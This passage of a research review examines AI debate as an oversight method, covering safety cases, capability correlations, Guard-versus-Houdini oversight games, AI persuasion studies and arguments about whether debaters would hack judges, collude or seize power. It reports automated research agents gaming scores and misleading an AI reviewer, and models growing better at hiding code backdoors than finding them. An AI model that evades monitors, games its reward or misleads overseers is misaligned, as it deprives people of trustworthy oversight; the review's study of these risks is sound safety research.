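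Bob's job is much easier in this protocol. He needs to know only how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her claims are false, so he could be a weaker system than she is. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Alice's job is still demanding, because to win honestly she must find a robust way to break up her claim and give the correct answer to every sub-claim that could come up.

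Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if debaters can consult human judgement but cannot see how it works. Any such rules require on the order of ρᵈ checks, which for the proof with 1,024 essential steps means checking more or less all of it.

So theory no longer requires debaters of unlimited ability, but how capable they must be depends on the argument. A critic of modest ability can be enough when a claim rests on plenty of overlapping evidence, or when the other side has written out its full argument. When a claim depends on one very long chain of reasoning, the critic must be skilled enough to find the weak step itself. These guarantees cover the worst possible liar, and a real debater may be less cunning, but a cautious developer has to plan for the worst case when the system is highly capable.

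### A safety argument that depends on debate

The UK's AI Security Institute has worked out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* imagines a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

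1. Debate training has brought the system close to its best possible play.
2. A system that plays this well gives dishonest or mistaken answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction from growing.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The fourth claim depends on how much a single bad decision can cost and how many decisions the system makes before the next round of training. If each decision can do at most £1,000 of damage and the system makes 50 before that round, the developer risks at most £50,000. That limit doesn't hold if a single decision could destroy the company.

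The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, so it also needs stability. It assumes that people judge the final small questions reliably, and that the system does not hold back in training by avoiding strategies it would rather not have reinforced. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the system won't hold back. The institute's researchers accept that no developer could make a strong case of this kind today.

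The safety case is meant to show that a system will not cause serious harm "despite being able to do so", so it also does not rely on the system being too weak to escape oversight or seize power. Debate provides evidence about how the system is disposed to behave, and the offline datacentre limits its opportunities to cause harm.

### Two demanding standards

The sketch requires a debate good enough to supervise a week or two of research. The competitiveness standard from *The “AI Debate” Debate* is stricter because the honest answers must be good enough to stop a malicious system from causing trouble. Paul Christiano probably wrote the reply that proposed this standard, since another participant calls part of it "Paul's concern".

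The same reasoning applies inside a laboratory. An overseer can catch a deceptive system only if it understands what the system is doing, so it has to keep up with that system. In debate, trusted AIs help to train new ones. If the trusted AIs fall behind, the argument goes, training will eventually settle on a new system that can outwit them. The person who opened the thread objected that an overseer could match the system it oversees without either matching the best AI elsewhere, so a developer with a lead of some months could run both at a safe level. The reply was that this means holding one system back so that it does not overpower the other, and that it was unclear how this arrangement would stay stable.

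The competitiveness standard requires a debater to match the system it argues against. If that system could cause a catastrophe, the debater probably could too, so the standard would probably leave people without a debater that is both useful and safe when they most need one. The theorems allow a partial exception, because under certain conditions an honest critic can compete with a stronger dishonest debater. No one has counted how many of the important arguments meet those conditions.

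A sceptic commenting on the 2024 study of weak judges by Kenton and colleagues thought debate should be judged by whether it could help to automate alignment research safely. The commenter hoped to be wrong, but did not expect systems too weak to cause a catastrophe to speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold. If that is right, developers will remain under pressure to build stronger systems and will badly need to know when debate is about to fail. The commenter knew of no research likely to provide that warning. Another participant was more optimistic about systems slightly smarter than people, at least where single errors do little harm and the system explores its options properly in training.

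If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 80 per cent of the work gives only a fivefold gain, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90 per cent. The speedup is therefore limited by the part that AI cannot take over.

### What automated researchers have managed

The best evidence on this comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, though their experiment did not involve debate. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half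 an hour on one chip, and saw its score before trying again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's score on every test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

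The leading method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were partial. The full system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap in the flattery runs used to compare it with simpler versions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did, which is fairer evidence in their favor.

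In a further experiment, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released model scored 72 per cent. This is encouraging for the idea of using a weaker system to make a stronger one safer. But the early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same audit that was used to measure the result.

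The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans.

These results are evidence against the sceptic's claim for research that has a good test. They don't refute the claim about the *most important* research, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how much faster a whole research programme would go. They also did not establish that Opus 4.8 is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which the sceptic's claim presupposes.

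### The work that has no score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argue that the remaining work is different in kind. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. One example is judging from a test result how a model will behave once it has real power, because nobody can safely check by giving it that power.

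Another is adding up evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a deceptive model one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they fail for the same reason, all three will miss it one time in ten, and a developer who assumes independence will underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this worse, because agents that share weights and training data will tend to share mistakes. Training on human approval also concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

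Debate is meant for tasks like these, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols can handle correlated evidence. Li and colleagues' protocol, for example, requires both sides to agree at the start on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as siding with the majority of papers. If the papers share a flaw that nobody has recognised, each may pass inspection and the rule will still give the wrong answer. A stronger debater might point out the flaw, but the judge would reward this only if they could follow the argument.

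The forum essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* accepts that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, but suggests using automated researchers to do an enormous amount of testing on oversight methods, which could then help with the conceptual research. Debate is one of the methods they could test. This seems sensible, but somebody would still have to decide whether success on the available tests carries over to questions that have no tests.

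For work with a reliable score, models of mid-2026 have already passed the usefulness threshold, and there is a window for as long as such models cannot cause a catastrophe. Deciding whether a new and more powerful model is safe sets a higher bar, and no experiment has shown how capable the debaters must be. A pivotal act requires still more capable debaters. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky says he is "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He is less comfortable with an AI that designs nanomachinery. Debaters arguing over such a design would need to understand it well enough to expose a fatal flaw, and that understanding is most of what they would need to produce a design themselves. If the plan fails whenever any of its thousand steps fails, it is also the kind of argument for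 which the theorems guarantee least, unless its designers can build in enough tests and fallbacks to make it robust.

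## Whether skill at argument, hacking and deception rise together

Debate already helps to grade mathematics and code, even with models much weaker than the strongest of 2026. Whether those models are also too weak to escape oversight or seize power depends on their other skills, such as hacking and deception. A better debater will usually be better at both if all three skills draw on one general competence. If each skill needs its own training, developers have more room to improve a model's debating without making it more dangerous. Researchers can examine this by giving many models many tests and seeing which scores rise together.

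### One number from many tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, reduced the results of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests to a single number per model. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and common sense. The method works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance (a measure of spread) is 1. Otherwise a test with widely scattered scores would dominate.
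3. Find the weights that spread the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. These weights are called the first principal component.
4. Add up each model's scores using those weights. The total is its capability score.

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results, and 78.3 per cent in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text.

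Those percentages follow almost entirely from how closely the tests agree with one another. If every pair among *b* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component captures a share of

(1 + (*b* − 1)*r*) / *b*.

If twelve tests were unrelated, the common factor, which researchers call general capability, would account for 1/12 of the variation in scores, or about 8 per cent. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between their tests, which implies a share of (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70 per cent. That is nearly the share they reported. The common factor therefore summarises the correlations without explaining them, and it is not evidence of a single faculty inside the networks.

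Researchers have also disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues published the first analysis of this kind for language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models' results on a collection of tests called HELM and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). Ilic (2023) found only one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a later analysis that found two, one that contributed to scores on every test and another for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can only find abilities that its tests cover. None of Ren and colleagues' twelve tests required a model to persuade anyone or hack into anything.

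*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) provides more specific evidence for the pessimists. Across about 100 public models, a handful of dimensions accounted for performance, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. Simple tests that involve no action were enough to predict precisely how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. This suggests that, in general models trained in the usual way, the skill at answering and explaining that a debater mostly needs comes together with skill at acting.

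### What is left when the common factor is removed

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines what the common factor doesn't explain, using the data behind an index that combines 39 tests. The first component captured about half of the variation, and the tests that mattered most to it all had positive weights. A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to operating a computer, doing office work and running a factory in a video game, and negative weights to understanding video and to the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

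Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data, and test scores look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so developers can only improve a model at all of them together. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and each takes its own work. Models still improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for that work.

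The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic apparently concentrated on coding and computer work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence, though even that spending is compatible with skills transferring widely between tasks.

Skill at argument and skill at hacking may rise together because they depend on the same underlying ability, or only because developers train models in both. The difference hardly matters for separation by default, because a commercial model will have a wide range of skills either way, but it matters a great deal for separation by design. If the link comes only from training, a developer could leave out the training that produces hacking skill and keep the training that produces skill at argument. If both skills depend on the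 same ability, making a model better at debate would also make it better at hacking, whatever the developer intended. Even if the link comes only from training, coding would be hard to leave out because customers pay for it, and finding faults in programs is a large part of breaking into them.

Epoch AI has also measured how closely pairs of tests agree. Across 17 tests, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models, so differences in the tests' scoring scales don't affect it.

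These figures probably overstate how closely skills are related. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes tests with results from a long period look more closely related than they are. Differences in model size create a similar problem in Ren and colleagues' sample. Their chat models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, which had a capability score of −7.56, to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 4.85. Those two would differ on almost any skill. A developer choosing between this year's debaters would learn more from correlations among models of similar age and size.

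### Knowing about hacking

Ren and colleagues also checked how general capability relates to knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, which made the correlations for dangerous knowledge negative. The table reverses those signs, so a positive figure means that more capable models had more of the listed property.

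| What the test measured | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 0.89 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | 0.67 |
| Seeking power in text adventure games | 0.46 |

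Cybersecurity knowledge and skill at QuALITY, the reading test from the early debate experiments, correlated about equally strongly with a model's general capability. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT correlate at about 0.82. So a 2024 model that knew enough to debate well about a long story usually also knew a good deal about computer security.

That supports the pessimists on security knowledge, but an intruder also has to find a fault in a particular system and recover when an attempt fails. Ruan's result gives some reason to expect this practical skill to follow too, but Ren and colleagues' questions did not test it.

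If scores follow a bell curve, then even with a correlation of 0.86, models with the same general capability will have cybersecurity scores that spread √(1 − 0.86²), or 51 per cent, as widely as the scores of all models together. At 0.68, the figure for Epoch AI's tests from different categories, 73 per cent of the spread remains. So two debaters of equal general capability could differ a good deal in what they know about hacking. Some of the remaining spread in scores is error in the tests, but some of it is within developers' control.

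The last two rows of the table concern disposition, and they fit the common factor less well. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish tests of what a model knows from tests of what it tends to do. A test of whether models can recognise ordinary moral considerations correlated with capability at 0.82, while the more capable models were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues found little difference between models in the adventure games. A developer can therefore roughly infer what a model knows from its general capability, but should be much more cautious about inferring how it will behave.

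### Four games between an overseer and an escapee

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* comes closest to a direct test, because it measures skill in debate and in deception against the same scale of general skill. Engels and colleagues had fourteen language models, the strongest of which was ChatGPT-4o, play four games. In each game, models played both the Guard, which represents the overseer, and the Houdini, which tries to get past it. The researchers measured general skill by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers.

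The researchers gave every model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. If those ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings mean even odds, and a Houdini rated 400 points above the Guard wins about ten games for every one it loses.

They expected skill at any game to follow general skill along a line with two flat ends. Below some level *g*₁, a model cannot play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level *g*₂, it cannot play any better, as with noughts and crosses. Between the two, its rating is *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), where *E*₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and *g* is general skill. The slope α shows how much of a gain in general skill carries over to the game. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed all three stretches clearly. The games about oversight gave a more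 varied picture:

| Game | What the Houdini has to do | Houdini's rating as general skill rises | Guard's rating as general skill rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers who vote to expel players | Rises in a roughly straight line | Rises more steeply |
| Debate | Argue so that the judge picks the wrong answer | Stays roughly flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program from a reviewer | Rises steeply, from a low start | Almost flat |
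| Wargames | Plan an AI's escape in a simulated story | Rises little if at all | Rises |

In the debate row, more capable debaters were no better at leading judges astray. Engels and colleagues conclude that arrangements like debate are strong candidates for robust oversight. But the same model played both debaters, so a stronger liar always faced a stronger opponent and the gains may have cancelled out. The flat line therefore doesn't rule out that the models got better at arguing, or that a strong liar would beat a weak opponent. The plotted results also come from a test of common misconceptions, where a judge's own knowledge helps.

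Backdoor Code is the closest to hacking, and its result is much more worrying. Guards started with an advantage, partly because Houdinis had to get their altered programs past tests they could not see. But as general skill rose, models quickly got better at hiding faults and barely improved at finding them. If both trends continue, models will eventually be better at hiding faults than at finding them.

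In these games, the skills did not rise at the same rate. The increase in general skill that gave debaters no edge over the judge made the models considerably better at sabotaging code, the skill closest to intrusion. Someone who upgraded a debater and watched only its debates would see nothing alarming, even though its other abilities had changed.

The level of skill at which a system's ability to evade oversight becomes dangerous also depends on the overseer. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general skill. Their estimates ranged from 9.4 per cent in Wargames to 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge guessing at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time. These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check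 has to succeed.

Whether adding intermediate overseers helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, a single check succeeds half the time. With one intermediate overseer, each of the two checks succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single check succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding the intermediate overseer lowers this to 6 per cent.

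In these games, the researchers instructed their models to deceive but did not train them to, so the results may understate what a model trained to deceive could do. They also stress that planning an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Their measure of general skill, Chatbot Arena ratings, is rough because people vote for answers they like. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between Arena ratings and their own capability score. The strongest models in the games date from early 2025 and are now several generations old.

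### Persuading people who can answer back

More recent evidence on persuasion comes from experiments in which AIs tried to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

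The AI did better than every group of human opponents. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
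| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and let them see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the AI's lead was still 4.1 points. In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

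The persuaders were ordinary commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to lead with information. This suggests that a company that builds a knowledgeable chatbot also builds a strong persuader. Paul Christiano had expected superhuman persuasion and superhuman research to arrive at about the same time, in either order. AI has now beaten skilled people at narrow forms of both. In research, Claude agents outdid human researchers' ideas on safety problems where results could be scored reliably.

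The AI's advantage came mainly from volume, which is reassuring because the designers of a debate can limit volume, as Google DeepMind did with its critic. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much they changed people's minds.

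Limiting length does not make the claims true. In these conversations, inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the other person thought they had been lied to. Failing to notice inaccurate claims is a serious weakness in a judge, and it appeared in conversations where nobody argued the other side.

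There is some evidence that honesty helps when a debater faces an opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed about subjective questions, then had them argue for and against those beliefs. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which is consistent with the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. We don't yet know whether this will hold for highly capable systems. If it does, persuading and deceiving will be less alike inside a debate than outside one, which would help debate even if both skills keep growing.

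The persuasion results also fall far short of the mind hack that Irving and colleagues worried about. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Temporarily moving someone's view of a policy by a dozen points is much easier than getting an engineer to connect a confined system to the internet. But the fading is little reassurance about evasion, because a debater that wants a false verdict needs to sway the judge only once, on one question, and only until she has voted.

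### The danger with the least evidence

Seizing power is the least measured of the three dangers. The adventure games that Ren and colleagues used record how often a model chooses to gain power in a written story. This measures its disposition, but gives little evidence of whether it could keep that power while people tried to take it back. In Wargames, another language model narrated and decided whether each plan succeeded. Escapes were common, but a plan that convinces a narrator may fail against an actual security team. Stronger models did not escape more often, which Engels and colleagues think may be because every model's plans fell into the same few categories.

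None of these studies measures the ability to seize power, so they can't show whether it rises with skill at argument. The closest thing to gaining resources in any of them is the charity experiment, in which people could give away at most £1. The view that the ability to seize power will emerge alongside useful debating skill therefore rests on Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments about planning, while the view that it will come later rests on how much more a takeover seems to require.

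### Which threshold comes first

Correlations cannot settle the order of the thresholds, as the invented scores for argument and intrusion showed. The straight-line part of Engels and colleagues' model makes clear which numbers could. A skill with slope α reaches a threshold rating *T* when general skill is

*g* = *g*₁ + (*T* − *E*₁)/α.

Useful debate has one such value and each danger has its own, and a window exists only if the value for debate is the lowest. The formula depends on the level at which each skill begins, how fast it grows and how much of it is enough, but not on the correlation between the skills.

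The ratings in the four games can't supply these numbers. Adding 100 points to every player's rating in one game would leave its predicted results unchanged, so a rating of 1,200 at hiding faults can't be compared with a rating of 1,100 at debate. Nobody has said what rating in Backdoor Code would indicate the ability to cause a catastrophe, either.

Epoch AI's index could in principle do better, because it puts different tests on one scale. For each test, it fits a curve that gives a model's expected score at each point on that scale. If researchers added a test of useful debate and a realistic test of intrusion, they could see which one models tend to pass first. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no such scale measures capability itself, and that equal steps on Epoch AI's index need not be equal steps in ability. This makes it hard to tell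 how wide a window is, but matters much less for whether one exists, since stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the order of two points on it.

Developers' training choices would still complicate the answer. A curve fitted to today's models shows the order in which skills appear when companies invest heavily in coding and computer use. A laboratory that trained a model only in argument, or trained one to specialise in hacking, might see a different order. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low overall index and still be very capable in its own field. Part of any correlation between tests may also come from steps they share. Reading a long program carefully, for example, helps a model both to repair it and to attack it.

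Researchers could measure this more directly by starting with debaters known to be useful, such as the one in Google DeepMind's training experiment. They could give those models, in the form in which they debate, realistic tests of hacking and of getting past an overseer, then test weaker debaters until the verdicts stopped being useful. The dangerous skills of the weakest useful debater would show whether a model can be useful for that task without being dangerous. None of the studies of debate or general capability described here did this, and a model's overall rank is a poor substitute because equally capable models can differ so much in what they are good at.

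## Whether an AI that tries to win a debate will look for ways to win outside it

Debate training rewards winning, and arguing well is only one way to win. Other ways include breaking into the computer running the debate, tampering with the record of the verdict, pressuring the judge and making a deal with the opponent. A debater capable of these things might never try them. Whether it would think of such plans and choose them is a question about its disposition. That question matters most to people who expect useful debaters to have dangerous skills, because they would be relying on the debaters not to use them.

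### Byrnes's dilemma

Readers argued about this in the comments on the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky, after MIRI published it in early 2022. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to debate with a dilemma:

- If the debaters plan in order to win, they will in all likelihood think of breaking out of their box and hacking the judge or the other debater.
- If they do not plan, they are too weak to do anything pivotal.

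The second half depends on a view of what research involves. Someone stuck on a problem tries a special case, sees that it leads nowhere and chooses another. Byrnes thinks a system gets good at this when reward shapes what it thinks as well as what it does. A system that has learned to direct its thoughts like this is already trying to achieve something, so a debater that never tries to achieve anything would be a poor researcher.

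Byrnes soon added a note to his original comment withdrawing the dilemma as a false dichotomy. A capable system may have to pursue some goal, but that goal could be to "win the debate while following the spirit of the debate rules". Many people compete this way. A tennis player may plan every point of a match and never think about drugging her opponent's water. So even if useful debaters must plan, they won't necessarily plan to escape.

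He kept a weaker claim, that debate training in its simplest form, with nothing added to shape the system's motives, is more than 50 per cent likely to make those motives destructive. He assumed a system that learns a model of the world and uses reward to decide what is good in it, which he thinks is roughly how people work. Evolution gave humans rewards connected with other people, so it is no surprise that most of us care about others and want to fit in. Those rewards have nothing to do with whether the pebbles on a pavement are an even or an odd number of centimetres apart, and practically nobody cares about that unless it helps with something else.

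Byrnes expects a debater to have no feelings either way about taking over the world, because debate training never rewards or punishes it. But the training does reward some aspect of winning, and he thinks the debater could probably get more of that by taking over.

Byrnes's argument depends on which aspect of winning the system comes to value. It might learn to value making arguments that survive criticism, getting the judge to agree, or having the computer record a win. All three earn much the same reward during ordinary training, so the training doesn't determine which one the system learns. They lead to different behavior only when the debater can do something other than debate. For example, a debater that valued recorded wins could get an unlimited number by taking control of the computer, while one that valued sound arguments would gain nothing from doing so. Byrnes says that which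 aspect the system learns will be at least somewhat random.

The comparison with pebbles fits today's debaters less well than it fits the system he imagined. A modern debater starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text about cheating, crime and tyranny, nearly all of it disapproving, and its developers have usually trained it further to behave well. It is unlikely to be as neutral about seizing power as a person is about pebbles. Whether its reluctance would hold under pressure is a separate question, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on it.

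Shah did not see why destructive motives should be the most likely result, since people seldom develop them. Byrnes said he might put the chance of bad motives as high as 80 or 90 per cent. Shah's own unstable estimate of 30 per cent was for catastrophe, which also requires the system to become able to act on those motives before people have got what they need from it. For example, if bad motives have a 60 per cent chance and lead to catastrophe half the time, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. Shah said he and Byrnes did not disagree all that much, which seems right.

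### Four ways of answering an opponent

Part of the trouble was that Shah used "trying" in a very strong sense, in which a system that tries to win a debate would take over the world to do so. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought this left out most of what the word usually covers. He imagined himself in a televised debate about gun control with a $1,000 prize, facing an opponent who says that people, not guns, kill people. He described four ways he might respond, which the right-hand column of the table adapts to an AI debater.

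| | The person on television | An AI debater that behaves similarly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Blurts out an angry dismissal before he can stop himself | Gives whatever reply such a remark usually gets |
| 2 | Remembers the prize, thinks about what would persuade a conservative judge, and picks the best of several replies | Searches for the statement most likely to win the judge's vote |
| 3 | Realises he could make far more than $1,000 by hijacking the broadcast to advertise his business, or by doing a deal with his opponent or the producers | Looks for a way to collude with the other debater or interfere with the verdict |
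| 4 | Ignores the question because he is busy building a swarm of machines to harvest the Sun's energy | Neglects the debate in favour of some much larger project |

Bensinger argued that the last three differ only in degree. In each case, the person searches for a strategy that will get him what he wants. The cases differ in how wide a range of strategies he considers and how good he is at finding the good ones. Even the outburst depends on some clever search in the brain, or it would not have produced a relevant insult. If Bensinger is right, a developer who wants the second kind of trying cannot count on a natural barrier to keep a system from developing the third.

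Shah agreed that the two ways of trying lie on a continuum. He did not see why, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, a system had to be at the far end before it could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe to below 50 per cent. In Shah's hopeful story, AI systems become capable enough to be decisive while they are still trying in the second way.

The second way isn't entirely honest, though. Bensinger's speaker remembers hearing that knife murders rose in a country that banned guns, sees that this would help the other side, and steers away from it, feeling slightly bad. A debater that never looks beyond the debate could still hide inconvenient facts. The opponent can bring those facts up, but debate has no such remedy for a debater that interferes with the judge.

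Bensinger's list also changes the speaker's aims along with the range of actions he considers. In the third case, he considers more kinds of action than in the second, but he also cares about his business instead of the prize. In the fourth, he has an entirely different aim. These changes need not go together in an AI. A system could want only to win the current debate and still consider every possible means, including breaking into the judge's computer. Another might have large ambitions for the world but argue scrupulously because it expected honest debate to serve them. The first system is the more immediate worry for debate because it needs no aim beyond winning, which training rewards.

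### A wider search or a better one

The disagreement then narrowed to whether a more capable planner considers more kinds of plans or mostly finds better plans of the same kinds. Shah found the second possibility plausible.

A commenter called dxu disagreed, arguing that a system moves through all four kinds of trying "in the limit of sufficient scaling", which is what it means for them to lie on a continuum. "Reflexive" describes some of a system's behavior, and a system will stop acting reflexively once it is powerful enough, whatever people called it when it was weak. dxu had also objected that Shah's decisive tasks would take a more powerful search than a person's. If the search itself is dangerous, confining it to a debate or calling it an oracle does not help, because the search may find that killing everyone scores well.

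Shah replied that he meant "reflexive" to describe the thinking behind an action, so the same action could be reflexive for one animal and planned for another. A person can reach into a transparent pipe for a sandwich without comparing different ways to get it. Shah had seen a video in which monkeys seemed to struggle with this and might have had to experiment, though he wasn't sure the video was accurate. An AI's intuitions might likewise become so good that it needs little explicit planning for tasks that a person would have to plan extensively. He was also worried about very capable intuition, since it might be enough to cause human extinction.

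dxu and Shah may both be right. dxu's claim is about the limit of capability, while Shah's only has to hold until systems are capable enough to be decisive. A debater might eventually consider every way to win, including those outside the debate, but first be useful for several years while it considers only arguments.

Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of improvement differ. Suppose a debater considers *n* plans before each turn, and each plan independently has a probability *p* of involving something outside the debate. The chance that it considers at least one such plan is

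1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the probability *p* that any one plan a debater considers is a way to win outside the debate is one in a thousand. A debater that considers 100 plans then has about a 10 per cent chance of thinking of at least one such plan, and a debater that considers 5,000 has a chance above 99 per cent. So if debaters improve by considering more plans, they will come up with outside ones even if *p* stays the same. If they improve as Shah hoped, their first ideas get better and they need to consider fewer plans. With 20 plans, the chance falls to 2 per cent. For a chess program, *p* is exactly zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be zero for a language model.

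A debater that thinks of an outside plan may still reject it. Let *h* be its chance of winning by argument and *s* its chance of winning by the outside plan, and suppose that a failed attempt loses the debate. A debater that cares only about winning will choose the outside plan whenever *s* is greater than *h*. If it also has some reluctance to break the rules, worth *c* in chances of winning, it will do so only when

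*s* − *c* > *h*.

In most tasks, a more capable system has a better chance of succeeding honestly, which makes cheating less attractive. But a debater in self-play faces an opponent that improves just as fast, so *h* stays at about one half on average, while *s* is likely to rise with skill at hacking and manipulation. A debater with the weaker case has even more reason to cheat. If it has a one in ten chance of winning by argument and an outside plan works one time in five, the outside plan is the better choice unless the debater's reluctance to cheat is worth at least a tenth. Debate training does little to create that reluctance because it punishes only attempts that fail or get caught, so most of it has to come from the model's other training.

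### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In 2022, the participants could argue only from analogies and from how they imagined such an AI would work. Since then, AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) have repeatedly gone outside the limits of their assigned tasks to complete them.

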